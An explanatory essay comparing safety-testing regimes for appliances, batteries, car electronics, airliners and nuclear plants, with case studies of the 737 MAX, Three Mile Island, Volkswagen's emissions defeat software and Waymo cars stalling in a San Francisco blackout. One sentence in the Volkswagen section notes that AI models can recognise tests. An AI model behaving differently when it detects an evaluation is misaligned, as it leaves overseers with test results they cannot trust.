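To pass, the appliance must not emit flames, molten metal or hazardous amounts of poisonous or ignitable gas. The wooden walls and floor of the test corner may not warm by more than 150 °C, and the insulation must still withstand a high voltage after it cools. An appliance with an electronic "off" switch also has to sit through static discharges, radio signals and voltage surges without starting up dangerously, since someone may have left a tea towel on the hob. (Armstrong and Pissoort's findings are a reason not to put too much trust in the radio test.)

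### Computers and medical devices

IEC 62368-1 covers computers, televisions, phones and similar equipment. IEC (2023) is the newer edition, and the 2018 text is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Audio / Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment* (2020). The standard treats abnormal conditions and single faults separately. To test abnormal conditions, the tester hangs card over the ventilation openings, jams the paper in a printer, loads the wrong size of paper, spills refill liquid into the machine, puts the batteries in backwards and sets the voltage selector incorrectly. Every safeguard must keep working unless one of these conditions causes a fault.

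To test single faults, the tester shorts or disconnects components whose failure could affect safety, and stalls a fan if that would heat the interior. The pass criterion is more lenient than for a toaster. A flame inside the equipment may burn for up to ten seconds, provided nothing around it catches fire.

Documentation or a printed warning can replace some of these tests. Components that already meet their own safety standards are largely exempt, and engineers may review earlier results instead of repeating a test. If a product is likely to be placed on a bed, its manufacturer can either pass a test with the openings in the bottom, sides and back covered together or print a warning not to use the equipment on bedding. The warning is much cheaper, but it works only if people read it.

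Medical devices follow IEC 60601-1, which starts from a list of faults and adds the maker's own risk analysis. Intertek explains that if a single component's failure could lead to a hazardous situation, testers must simulate that failure, one fault at a time. Components are chosen with regard to the risk over the device's expected service life. The list is therefore more open than the one for appliances, but it also depends more on the maker's ability to imagine what could go wrong.

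The tests for medical equipment exclude some fault conditions because too little energy is available to start a fire. IEC interpretation sheets set the thresholds at 15 watts or 900 joules, the energy that 15 watts delivers in a minute. They also allow surfaces operators can touch to reach 105 °C during a single fault, with a warning in the instructions.

Nearly all of these are type tests, done on a sample that represents the design. A type test on a good sample will not find a factory wiring mistake that disables every tenth cut-out. Manufacturers need separate checks on the production line, which the appliance standard puts in a non-binding annex.

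### Batteries

A lithium-ion battery contains both the fuel for a fire and the energy to start one. When a cell gets too hot, reactions inside it release heat, which speeds up the reactions. This process, called thermal runaway, cannot be switched off once it has started.

The appliance standard tests what happens when the charging system is used with a damaged battery. In one test, the tester charges a single cell of an empty pack so that the cells are out of balance, then charges the whole pack. In another, the tester short-circuits one cell before charging starts. In a third, the tester creates a short circuit in the charger while a full pack is connected. The tester watches for at least seven hours. The battery must not explode or ignite, though cells may release gas through their vents.

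UN 38.3, part of the United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria*, covers lithium batteries in transport. The same cells go through five tests in a row: low air pressure (as in an aircraft hold), temperature swings between 72 °C and −40 °C, vibration, mechanical shock, and an external short circuit at about 57 °C. Other samples undergo crushing or a blow from a 9.1-kilogram weight, overcharging, and forced discharge. The pass criteria vary with the severity of the test. After vibration, a battery must not leak and must keep at least 90% of its voltage. After the short circuit or the blow, it may no longer work, but it must not have burned, ruptured or heated beyond 170 °C.

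UN 38.3 tests whether a cell resists certain kinds of abuse. UL 9540A, a test method for the large batteries that store electricity for buildings and power grids, examines what happens if a cell fails anyway. The tester forces a cell into thermal runaway, usually with a heater wrapped around it, and collects the gas it releases. If the cell burns or the gas is flammable, testing moves up to a module of many cells, then to a complete cabinet with other cabinets and walls nearby, and if necessary to a full installation with its sprinklers. At each level, the tester observes whether the runaway spreads.

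UL 9540A produces measurements that fire codes and local fire authorities use to set the spacing between cabinets. In terms of the earlier formula, the test measures the harm given the condition, but not how often cells fail. That is sensible for a manufacturing defect that might affect one cell in several million. But heating one cell does not resemble a flood, or a faulty controller overcharging a hundred cells at once.

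### Functional safety: choosing faults and counting what the diagnostics catch

A plant's emergency shutdown system or a car's electronic steering contains thousands of parts, so engineers need a systematic way to decide which to break in tests. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to cars. Both use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail. For each entry, they work out the effect on the surrounding circuit and then on the whole system, estimate how often the failure will happen, and note whether anything would detect it. They use the finished table to decide where to change the design and which faults to inject.

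Diagnostics are the checks that a system runs on itself while it is working. IEC 61508 measures them by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that they detect:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

Take an electronic overheating cut-out with a temperature sensor, a processor and a relay. These figures are invented:

| How the cut-out fails | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Share detected | Detected | Undetected |
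|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too low | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Processor keeps the relay closed | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Relay contacts weld shut | 200 | 99% | 198 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | | 348 | 52 |

The coverage is 348 ÷ 400, or 87%. If technicians test the cut-out once a year, the formula λT/2 gives an average probability of about 0.0002 that an undetected failure has disabled it. Without diagnostics, the probability would be about 0.0018, nearly eight times as high. This calculation counts only undetected failures and assumes that the heater switches itself off when the diagnostics find a fault. In the table, the processor accounts for 40 of the 52 undetected failures, so it is the part to work on next.

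A product with high diagnostic coverage can still be unsafe. Suppose the maker buys a cheaper relay that welds shut ten times as often, and the diagnostics still catch 99% of those failures. Dangerous failures rise to 2,200 per billion hours, of which the diagnostics detect 2,130. Coverage improves from 87% to 97%, but undetected failures rise from 52 to 70. Both standards therefore combine coverage or a similar ratio with targets for the absolute failure rate.

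The percentages in the third column often come from tables. IEC 61508 credits common diagnostic techniques with at most 60%, 90% or 99%, depending on the technique. Engineers check such a claim on a real design with fault injection. On hardware, they cut wires, short pins or disturb the power supply. In software, they flip bits in memory, corrupt messages or stop a task. In simulation, they can fix at 0 or 1 any of millions of points inside a chip that no probe could reach. Engineers tend to combine these methods because a simulation is only as accurate as its model of the chip, and the physical methods reach fewer places.

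If engineers inject 300 processor faults and the diagnostics catch all of them, then by the rule of three the diagnostics probably miss less than 1% of such faults. This estimate holds only if the 300 are a fair sample of the faults that occur in service. Because bits are easy to flip, a test campaign can include many flipped bits and few cracked solder joints.

ISO 26262 grades each hazard from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the injury could be, how often a car is in the relevant situation and how easily the driver could keep control. At level D, at least 99% of the failures that could by themselves violate the safety goal must be safe or controlled by a safety mechanism. The separate target for latent faults is 90%. The calculation usually leaves out combinations of three or more independent faults. The standard recommends fault injection more strongly at the higher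 levels.

Both standards require the assessor to be more independent of the designers when more is at stake, but the assessor need not be a public authority. Whether an outside check is legally required depends on separate legislation, such as the EU Machinery Regulation for machines.

### Aircraft: a budget for each failure

The American rule for the systems of large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309, ties the permitted probability of a failure to the severity of its effect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote it in 2024, and the numbers are in the FAA's guidance:

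| Effect of the failure | Requirement | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins or a much higher workload for the crew | Remote | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | At most 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never the result of a single failure | At most 1 in a billion |

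The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation that regulators made decades ago. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures. Dividing the rate of one per 10 million hours equally among them gives a limit of one per billion hours for each failure.

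The ban on single failures applies whatever their calculated probability. An engineer who calculates that a valve will jam once in 50 billion hours still cannot let the aircraft depend on that valve alone. The ban protects against mistakes in the calculation, which are quite likely because, as Butler and Finelli showed, no practical test could confirm such a low failure rate.

The 2024 rewrite also set explicit limits on latent failures. Designers must eliminate significant ones where practical and otherwise shorten the time they can stay hidden. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must be no more than 1 in 1,000. Once that failure is present, the catastrophe must still be "remote" (no more than 1 in 100,000). Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 100 million, so a design at both limits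 would still be ten times more likely to fail catastrophically than the overall target allows.

Engineers show most of this on paper. For each dangerous outcome, they draw a tree of the failures that could combine to produce it and multiply the probabilities along the branches. They separately look for events that could defeat several branches together, such as a burst engine disc cutting through two hydraulic lines. They then check the most important assumptions with tests on rigs, in simulators and in flight. For a few failures, manufacturers break real hardware. Under a companion rule, the engine maker makes a fan blade come off at full speed, and the engine must contain the damage without catching fire. The FAA approves the results, though it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff.

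### Nuclear plants: accidents on paper and protection on test

Nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand a fixed set of design-basis accidents without serious damage to the fuel. The classic example is a sudden, complete break of the largest cooling pipe. Engineers also assume that one component of the safety systems fails at the worst moment, and they use deliberately pessimistic values for temperatures, flows and delays. Design-extension conditions go beyond these accidents to include events such as the loss of all alternating-current power or a melting core. For these, engineers aim to limit the harm and may use more realistic assumptions.

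Physical experiments support the calculations. Between 1978 and 1985, researchers in Idaho repeatedly drained the cooling water from LOFT, a 50-megawatt (thermal) reactor that the US government had built for this purpose. Regulators could then check the computer programs against real, if small, losses of coolant.

Staff at an operating plant test its protection systems without recreating an accident. IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2007) requires that operators be able to show that instruments and controls important to safety are ready to act if needed. They can do this through periodic tests or continuous self-checking by the computers. The 2007 edition gave self-checking a larger role as an alternative to periodic tests and set requirements for its coverage and for watchdog timers. How strict the requirements are depends on the importance of the function. These checks can reveal failed equipment,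 such as a dead sensor, but not an inadequate design, such as a wall that is too low.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had many backups for a failed generator, but most of them were in the path of the same tsunami. When an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid on 11 March 2011, the running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. A tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres arrived less than an hour later. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had estimated a maximum tsunami height of about 6 metres, and the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea. The water flooded generators, switchboards and batteries. Reactors 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power, and three of their cores melted. One air-cooled diesel generator at reactor 6 kept running.

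The European Union responded with "stress tests" of its nuclear plants. Operators had to disregard how probable each event was and assume that their protections failed one after another. They considered earthquakes, floods and other extreme weather, then the loss of all electrical power, the loss of the water that carries away the reactor's heat, and both losses together. For each case, they reported how far conditions could worsen before a "cliff edge", the point where a small further change makes the outcome much worse, and how many hours staff would have before fuel damage began. National regulators reviewed the operators' reports. Teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports and visited selected sites.

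The stress tests found weaknesses in plants that had met their licence conditions for years. The European Commission's summary of October 2012 lists four reactors whose staff would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or the means of removing heat. Many operators then bought mobile generators and pumps or built protected storage for them. But the stress tests were an engineering review and did not include physical trials, such as flooding a diesel generator room. A separate group dealt with deliberate attacks.

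### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Conditions covered | Physical test or analysis | Who checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household appliances (IEC 60335-1) | Blocked heat, shorted controls, stalled motors, electronic faults, faulty protective circuits | Mostly physical | Maker or test house, depending on the country | Most pairs of faults, defects in individual units |
| Computers and audio-video equipment (IEC 62368-1) | Covered vents, jams, user mistakes, single component faults | Physical, with data reviews | Maker or test house | Independent double faults, faults in exempt components |
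| Medical devices (IEC 60601-1) | Listed single faults and those from the risk analysis | Physical or theoretical | Test house, and regulators for riskier devices | Hazards missing from the risk analysis |
| Batteries in transport (UN 38.3) | Pressure, heat, shock, crushing, short circuit, wrong charging | Physical | Maker or outside laboratory | Spread of a fire between cells, long-term aging |
| Storage batteries (UL 9540A) | Forced thermal runaway | Physical | Laboratory, then fire authorities | How often cells fail, many simultaneous failures |
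| Safety electronics (IEC 61508) | Random hardware faults, some common causes | Analysis with fault injection | Assessor, more independent at higher levels | A failure rate for design errors |
| Car electronics (ISO 26262) | Single and latent double faults | Analysis with fault injection | Assessor, often from the same company | Functions that are unsafe without a fault |
| Airliner systems (14 CFR 25.1309) | All foreseeable failures and combinations | Mostly analysis, with rig and flight tests | FAA and its delegates | A failure rate for design errors |
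| Nuclear plants | Design-basis accidents, design extensions, extreme hazards | Analysis, with routine tests of protection | National regulator, foreign reviewers in the stress tests | Hazards larger or stranger than the analysts imagined |

### Limits that the regimes share

Every regime works from a list of faults, and additions to these lists tend to come late. Lithium-ion batteries had been on the market for almost thirty years when the 2020 text of the appliance standard added specific requirements for them. The same revision added tests for cyber security, and IEC's *Amendment 1* has since added terms for keeping safety-related software separate from other software. According to the foreword in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, meeting these general requirements does not completely guarantee safety, because they cannot cover every detail of every appliance.

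The single-fault assumption keeps the number of tests manageable. A circuit with 200 two-lead components has 400 single faults if each component can fail open or short. It has 79,600 pairs of faults in different components, and testing them all at an hour each would take about nine years of continuous work. As with the heater, the assumption is reasonable only if somebody finds the first fault before a second occurs.

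It also requires the faults to be independent. If a plant installs two of the cut-outs from the example and tests both once a year, the chance that hidden, independent failures have disabled both is on average about 7 in 100 million. Under IEC 61508, engineers add an allowance for failures with a common cause, typically a few per cent of each unit's failures. With an allowance of 5%, the chance that both are disabled rises to about 1 in 90,000, more than 150 times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from common-cause failures, whose percentage engineers estimate from a checklist and cannot easily measure.

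Failure-rate calculations mostly leave out design errors. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and aviation guidance do not require a failure rate for software. Instead, they prescribe development methods, reviews and tests that become stricter as the hazard grows. This approach is consistent with Butler and Finelli's result, but nobody can convert a thorough review into a probability of failure. ISO 26262 also leaves out functional insufficiency, so standard-writers later produced separate documents for automated driving.

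Test conditions include assumptions about how people will behave. The locked-motor test lasts 30 seconds for a hand-held mixer because its user will presumably let go. Many of the electronic fault tests are also shorter when the user could notice the fault. A car hazard gets a lower grade if most drivers could keep control. An airliner's safety analysis can assume that the crew will recognise a failure and respond correctly, which proved wrong in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Bench tests of such equipment do not normally include a confused or sleeping user.

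Defenders of these regimes reply that tests were never meant to cover everything, and that analysis and safety margins cover part of the rest. Engineers can use a fault tree to examine thousands of combinations of faults that no laboratory could stage. Double insulation, a ban on dangerous single failures and pessimistic accident calculations all give some protection against events that nobody listed. The Onagawa nuclear plant is good evidence that margins help. It was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was, and a tsunami of about 13 metres reached it. Its engineers had originally estimated a maximum tsunami height of about 3 metres but built the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea. The ground sank by a metre in the earthquake, but the main buildings stayed above the wave, although water got into one through an underground route.

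The reply is strongest where engineers can increase a quantity such as height, thickness or voltage, for example by building a wall five times as high as the expected wave. It is much weaker for software, because engineers cannot offset a coding error in this way.

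## What happened when tests left out the malfunction that mattered?

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing had pilots in an engineering simulator respond to a flight-control function that activated when it should not have, the malfunction that later brought down two of the airliners. Boeing simulated only the activation and left out the faulty sensor reading that would cause it. That reading would also have set off several alarms.

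### The 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is already high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

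The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed how Boeing had assessed this hazard. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process…* (2019), engineers made the simulated stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column get heavier. Boeing said it wanted to study the pilots' response to the movement, whatever its cause.

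In a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading that activates MCAS also shakes the captain's control column, which is the warning of a stall, and distorts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers alerts that the two sides disagree. The simulator tests and the safety report that NTSB reviewed left out these other effects. The test pilots had one fairly clear problem to solve, and nobody measured how well they would have recognised it among several others.

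Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the unwanted movement and could counteract it with normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It assumed they would also immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

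On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic" on the scale used with 14 CFR 25.1309. If Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, the rule's ban on single failures would have ruled out a design in which one sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

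On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's column began to shake as the nose lifted off the runway. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. Later in the flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

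A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight, despite the same fault. They countered several pushes before the captain switched off the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again for the rest of the flight.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the symptoms to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor jumped to a reading 59 degrees above the right one. This crew did switch off the motor, but the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that the motor was on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

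NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never in the way Boeing and the FAA had assumed. That is strong evidence against the assumptions, but weaker evidence that a more complete simulation would have changed the design. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and a few of them might have coped well even with every alarm sounding. NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports and did not analyse the crews' actions in detail.

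The difficulty was already known. The NTSB compares the accidents with the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, when blocked airspeed probes produced a series of messages that did not help the crew identify the cause. As early as 2002, a joint FAA-industry study had reported that engineers had no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, on the MAX and other airliners. It also asked for validated ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

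Congress addressed much of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments for significant design changes, and those assessments must consider how a failure affects the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates review of a safety assessment to a manufacturer's staff.

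The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews prioritise their actions. Congress later exempted applications submitted by December 2020, including those for two more versions of the MAX. In exchange, it required other improvements, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing had already changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too high.

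### Three Mile Island

A pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. If the pressure rises too far, a power-operated relief valve opens and lets some steam out. If it rises further, larger, spring-loaded safety valves open too. Operators can close a block valve if the relief valve leaks.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped, and heat built up in the reactor. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the electrical signal to open the valve stopped, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. A gauge reading also led them to believe that there was too much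 water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted before they regained control.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that such valves had failed 11 times before at plants with reactors from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox, and had stuck open in nine of those failures. In one of them, at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant in 1977, operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, before it could damage the fuel. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

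Despite this history, the American code for pressure equipment did not require anyone to certify the relief valve. Burns, Deegan and colleagues (1982) explain in *Review of Pressurizer Safety Valve Performance…* that safety analysts calculated whether the plant could survive a rise in pressure without the relief valve. That was cautious about a valve that fails to open, but a valve that fails to close leaves an opening in the cooling system. The code did cover safety valves, but only with steam flowing through them. Some accidents would send water or a mixture of water and steam through the same valves.

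The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed this with item II.D.1 of NUREG-0737, its 1980 list of requirements arising from the accident. Plant owners had to show by testing that relief and safety valves would open and close again under the flow conditions expected in operation and in accidents. They also had to assume the single failure that would put the largest forces on the valves, and to include the controls, pipes and supports. The requirement did not cover accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down. Item II.D.3 dealt with the misleading light by requiring a direct indication of whether a valve was open.

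The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded by electricity companies, ran the tests for plant owners at three sites over a year and a half. It passed steam and water through ten relief valves, switching from one to the other during some tests, and all ten performed acceptably on the whole. It also ran about 116 tests on nine safety valves, which opened and closed as required but also behaved in ways that the safety calculations had not assumed.

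Some plants keep a plug of water in a bend of pipe below the safety valve. In the tests, the valve let this water drain before opening fully on steam, often at a higher pressure than when there was no plug. The effect of such a delay depends on how fast the pressure is rising. Burns and colleagues calculate that a ten-second delay adds about 30 pounds per square inch if the pressure rises by 3 pounds per square inch each second. If it rises by 300 each second, a one-second delay adds about 300. Some valves also chattered on steam, and pressure waves occurred in the inlet pipes when water flowed. One model needed adjustment before it passed its rated flow of steam.

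Burns and colleagues, who worked for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, argue that some of these results overstate the danger in its plants. The test rig raised the pressure by 300 to 350 pounds per square inch each second, whereas the most they expected in a Westinghouse plant was 240. That is a fair objection to applying the measured delays directly, but Westinghouse also had an interest in making it. The results also came up in the licensing case over whether to restart Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1. In August 1981, the board hearing the case ordered NRC staff to explain the significance of the unsatisfactory safety-valve tests.

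The new tests also had a gap in their coverage of block valves. An operator at Three Mile Island finally stopped the leak by closing the block valve, and NUREG-0737 required block valves to be able to do this. But according to NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*, EPRI's programme had included only limited testing of them by the time of that review.

A water test also might not have caught the original fault. The valve at Three Mile Island opened on steam and failed to close seconds later, before water had reached it. Repeated tests on steam, or even just a serious look at the earlier failures, might have caught it.

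### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars worked as their designers intended, so the emissions software was deceit rather than a malfunction. The case is still comparable to the two accidents because the official test covered only one predictable condition, which allowed the cars to perform well in that condition and badly everywhere else.

European regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car's driven wheels on rollers. Under the cycle in use at the time, a driver followed the same sequence of speeds in every test, covering 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes. American cycles were different but equally fixed. Fixed cycles make results comparable, but they also make the test easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the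 air pressure to detect whether a test was under way. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the engine gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

In 2013, a team at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by putting portable analysers in three diesel cars and driving them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road as well, so the high readings could not be explained by diesel engines in general or by the measuring equipment.

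The road tests alone could not show why the results differed. Volkswagen first offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator found that the updated cars still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the deception in September 2015 after officials threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception.

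The European Union added an on-road test called Real Driving Emissions. A tester drives for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways, with an analyser attached to the exhaust. Work on the test had started in 2011, after the European Commission's scientists found that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. But the scandal made it harder for governments to delay binding limits. From September 2017, new diesel models could emit at most 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU later lowered this to 1.43 times, with the extra 0.43 meant to allow for measurement error.

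Traffic, weather and the driver now vary from test to test, so a car's software can't detect the test from the car's speeds. The rules still limit test conditions, for example to temperatures between −7 and 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres. A manufacturer could in principle design a car to perform well only within these limits, but it would gain less because much ordinary European driving falls within them.

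### What a better test would have needed

Repeating the original tests would have achieved little in any of these cases. Boeing could have repeated the simulated stabiliser movement any number of times without triggering a false stall warning. Valve makers could have certified every safety valve on steam without learning how it handled water. More laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars would have made matters worse, because each pass would have added to a clean but meaningless record.

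Boeing's engineers simulated the movement of one part without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. If they had put the fault in the sensor, the simulator could have passed the false reading to every system that uses it, and the alarms would have appeared even if nobody had anticipated them. This kind of test costs more because the simulator has to reproduce the connections between systems as well as the movement of one part. It also needs pilots who have not been told what will fail.

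The valve tests needed an accident analysis to establish what would flow through the valve, and at what temperature and pressure. Without one, a laboratory can carry out a certification test perfectly under conditions that the accident will not produce.

Publishing a longer list of test conditions would have been of limited help with Volkswagen's cars, because the company could have programmed the software to recognise those conditions too. If a product can recognise tests, testers have to keep some conditions secret or measure the product in ordinary use. AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, though they can do so without being programmed to. Secret or varied conditions make results harder to compare, and a manufacturer may reasonably complain about failing a test that its competitor did not face. As a compromise, the EU kept the laboratory test and added a road test.

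All three investigations began after someone had found harm or wrongdoing, so they cannot show how often an omitted condition matters. Engineers leave out many conditions that never hurt anyone. To criticise a test plan fairly, one has to ask whether the engineers who wrote it could have identified the important omission beforehand.

### Can anyone list the failures in advance?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems nobody can foresee every combination of failures. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. Perrow starts from the observation that equipment, procedures and people all fail now and then, usually in minor ways. He then asks what happens when several failures occur together, and thinks the answer depends on two properties of the system.

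One property is interactive complexity. In a simple production line, a failure at one station affects the next in an obvious way. In a complex system, one part serves several purposes, unrelated parts sit close together, and operators rely on indirect readings. Failures can therefore combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. The other property is tight coupling, in which one event follows another quickly, leaving little time to think. Perrow argues that if a system has both properties, some accidents are bound to happen, however rarely. He calls them "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system.

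The arithmetic supports his argument. The circuit of 200 two-lead components, which had 79,600 possible pairs of faults, has about 10.5 million combinations of three. Testing those at an hour each would take about 1,200 years, and testing the combinations of four would take about 118,000. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve stuck while its indicator light misled the operators, and closed valves were blocking the backup supply of feedwater. A test plan based on single faults would probably not have included that combination.

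Adding protection may not solve the problem, because each new device can fail and can interact with the rest of the system. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, because its accidents could be catastrophic and alternatives existed. He thought systems such as aviation and chemical plants were worth improving.

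In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous and complicated systems with very few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations", as the researchers called them, included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. In reply to Perrow, the researchers argue that an organisation does not need a complete list of failures if its people catch small failures before they combine.

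The researchers describe several habits that make this possible. Staff report minor errors without being punished, train constantly, check one another's work, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it, regardless of rank. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting that the deck is unsafe. In a well-known example, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck. The commander diverted the aircraft already in the air until someone found the tool, and formally commended the sailor the next day.

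The MAX and Three Mile Island accidents fit this reply rather well, because each had a clear forerunner. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since the company had been warned about the stuck valve and the operators' likely mistake but had not passed the warning on. At Lion Air, the crew of the flight before the crash reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer. According to the final Indonesian accident report, they did not record that the control column had been shaking or that they had needed the runaway stabiliser procedure. The next crew took over the aircraft without knowing either fact.

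The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow, because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan found records of many dangerous near misses, including some that involved the safety systems themselves. He also found signs that military organisations had concealed errors or explained them away. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte objected that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement, since the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents.

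The high-reliability school's evidence also has a statistical weakness. The researchers chose organisations with good safety records, but such records are weak evidence about very rare events. Their case is strongest for failures that happen often enough for people to practise on, such as a bad landing or a mislaid tool. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day at sea, but nuclear plant operators may never see a relief valve stick open in their whole careers, and they learn about it mainly from the simulator.

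## How have driverless cars fared in conditions outside ordinary traffic?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company and the leader in the US market, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even so, some stood at junctions and in traffic lanes long enough to block buses and fire engines.

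The trouble came from a precaution the cars take at some dark traffic signals, where they ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can safely go and wait for the reply. According to Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed at noon, and the cars had no notable problems for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

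A hypothetical example shows why the change was so sudden. Suppose the remote assistants can answer ten requests a minute. If cars send five a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If they send twelve, the backlog grows by two every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the next one will wait six minutes. The real figures are not public. Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waiting cars also block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed to images of this and observed that such a jam is hard to clear if the company handles each car in isolation.

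Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, which fits the remaining 4%. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars. Waymo objects that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The objection is fair, but the company has not published a breakdown. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld even the total.

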